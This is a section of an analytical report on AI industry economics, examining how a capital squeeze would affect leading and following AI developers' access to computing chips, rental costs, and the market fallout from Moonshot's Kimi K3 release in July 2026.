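Even if factories stopped making chips, the leading AI developers could grow by taking over chips that other companies use. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. With xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory included, the total was probably under half. The rest ran smaller developers' models and other systems, such as video recommenders and image generators.

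In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together hold 20% of the world's computing, and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples, would double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. This room for growth would help them through a short squeeze, but they would have to pay for the extra computing. The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, so doubling OpenAI and Anthropic's share would take another 2.4 to 3.2 million. At $2 an hour each, those would rent for $42 billion to $56 billion a year. That is most of Anthropic's annual revenue, and Anthropic has already committed all of that revenue.

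Without investors, Anthropic and OpenAI could not easily outbid the rest of the world. Google could expand more cheaply, because it owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing and used about half of that for its cloud business. As cloud customers' contracts ended, it could keep more chips for its own models, possibly including some that Anthropic rents.

Followers need so few chips that leaders would be unlikely to leave them with none. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Z.ai's non-staff research spending would rent about 28,000 H100-equivalents for a year at $2 an hour, less than 0.2% of the world's total. Competition could still raise rents. If rents doubled, a follower with a fixed budget would get half as much computing and fall about three months further behind, according to the formula for a follower's share. Leaders with strong sales could bear the increase more easily.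 Anthropic earned $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter. Z.ai earned about $0.40 per dollar in the first half of the year, assuming all its non-staff research spending and cost of sales went on computing.

A squeeze could also make chips cheaper to rent, because start-ups that ran out of money would give up their rented capacity, and owners with debts would rather accept a lower rent than leave chips idle. Something similar happened on a small scale in November 2026, when Asian data centres that had lost Chinese customers began looking for American ones and the rent for a B300 fell 7% in about four weeks. It was still 58% higher than a year earlier.

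Moonshot couldn't use the chips that became available in Malaysia or Singapore because the rule had restricted its access. Those chips were more likely to help its American competitors. The limit on chips also caused a small capital squeeze, as some owners lost access to credit. According to Nanos and colleagues, banks reportedly put loans on hold for projects linked to Chinese tenants, and operators tried to sell their chips.

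### How Kimi K3 affected the leaders' capital

Followers can also make capital scarcer for leaders, as DeepSeek briefly did in January 2025. The day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, share indexes fell by more than 6% in South Korea and Taiwan, where many chipmakers are based, and by 4% in Japan, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). In the United States, Nvidia lost 2.2% and the Nasdaq index lost 1.4%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026) reported that the main index of chipmakers closed 20% below its recent peak.

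Part of that week's fall in American chip shares came before investors had seen K3, so K3 was not the only cause. The chip index lost about 10% over the week, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026). Chip shares had already fallen on 16 July, when Alphabet lost almost 4.5% after reports that it had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026).

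The leaders' own valuations matter more for their ability to raise money. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reports that Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading firm IG, said estimates of the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by $314 billion. If so, selling a new investor 5% of each company would have raised about $16 billion less than before, which is close to what a leader spends on research in a year. But estimates for unlisted companies can recover quickly, and the fall does not show that lenders charged the leaders more.

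Investors punished another follower, Z.ai, much more severely. Its shares fell almost 40% in two trading sessions because K3 had replaced its models as the best published in China. A follower that relies on selling shares can therefore lose much of its funding when a rival releases a better model, even if the leaders remain strong.

Malik Ahmed Khan of the research firm Morningstar thought the sell-off in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft was misplaced, because he did not expect American companies to adopt Chinese open-weight models to save money. But InternetUA reports that the delivery company DoorDash already used Moonshot's models for simpler tasks and Anthropic's for the hardest. Lango (2026) argued in *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3* that cheap models could increase demand for chips, and pointed out that K3 ran into a chip shortage. Lango writes for an investment newsletter that recommends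 shares, but Moonshot's rush to find more computing power supports the argument.

The effect is partly self-limiting. If a low-cost follower frightened investors enough to slow the leaders, the follower would later have fewer new models to learn from. In 2025, investors also returned within weeks.

### The version that survives

The best argument for the original conclusion is that outside capital mainly pays for growth. A squeeze would not make an existing capability more expensive to reproduce, and the amount followers must spend would rise more slowly. Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek all entered the winter of 2026 with enough cash for at least a year or two of research at their current scale, and the richest technology companies could pay for their own research indefinitely. These are good reasons to expect several developers to stay near the frontier during a short squeeze.

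But most of that cash came from investors. Among the developers that came within six months of the public frontier in the second half of 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai relied on outside capital, while Amazon paid for Ergo out of a far larger business. DeepSeek had once come that close on its owner's money, but fell back before it sold any shares. Moonshot and Z.ai may not have needed every dollar they raised, since money was easy to get. Still, no small company has stayed within six months of the frontier through several releases on its own income, and a squeeze would be a hard time to try.

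For about two years, a capital squeeze would stop expansion and new entrants before it stopped the developers already near the frontier, including some of the largest. Followers that had already raised money could stay close if they could still get chips and the leaders kept selling access to good models. In a longer squeeze, staying within six months of the frontier would increasingly require large profits from another business, or an exceptionally rich owner or state willing to keep increasing the budget. Many more developers could stay a year behind without outside capital, because the first year costs only $0.3 billion to $0.5 billion.
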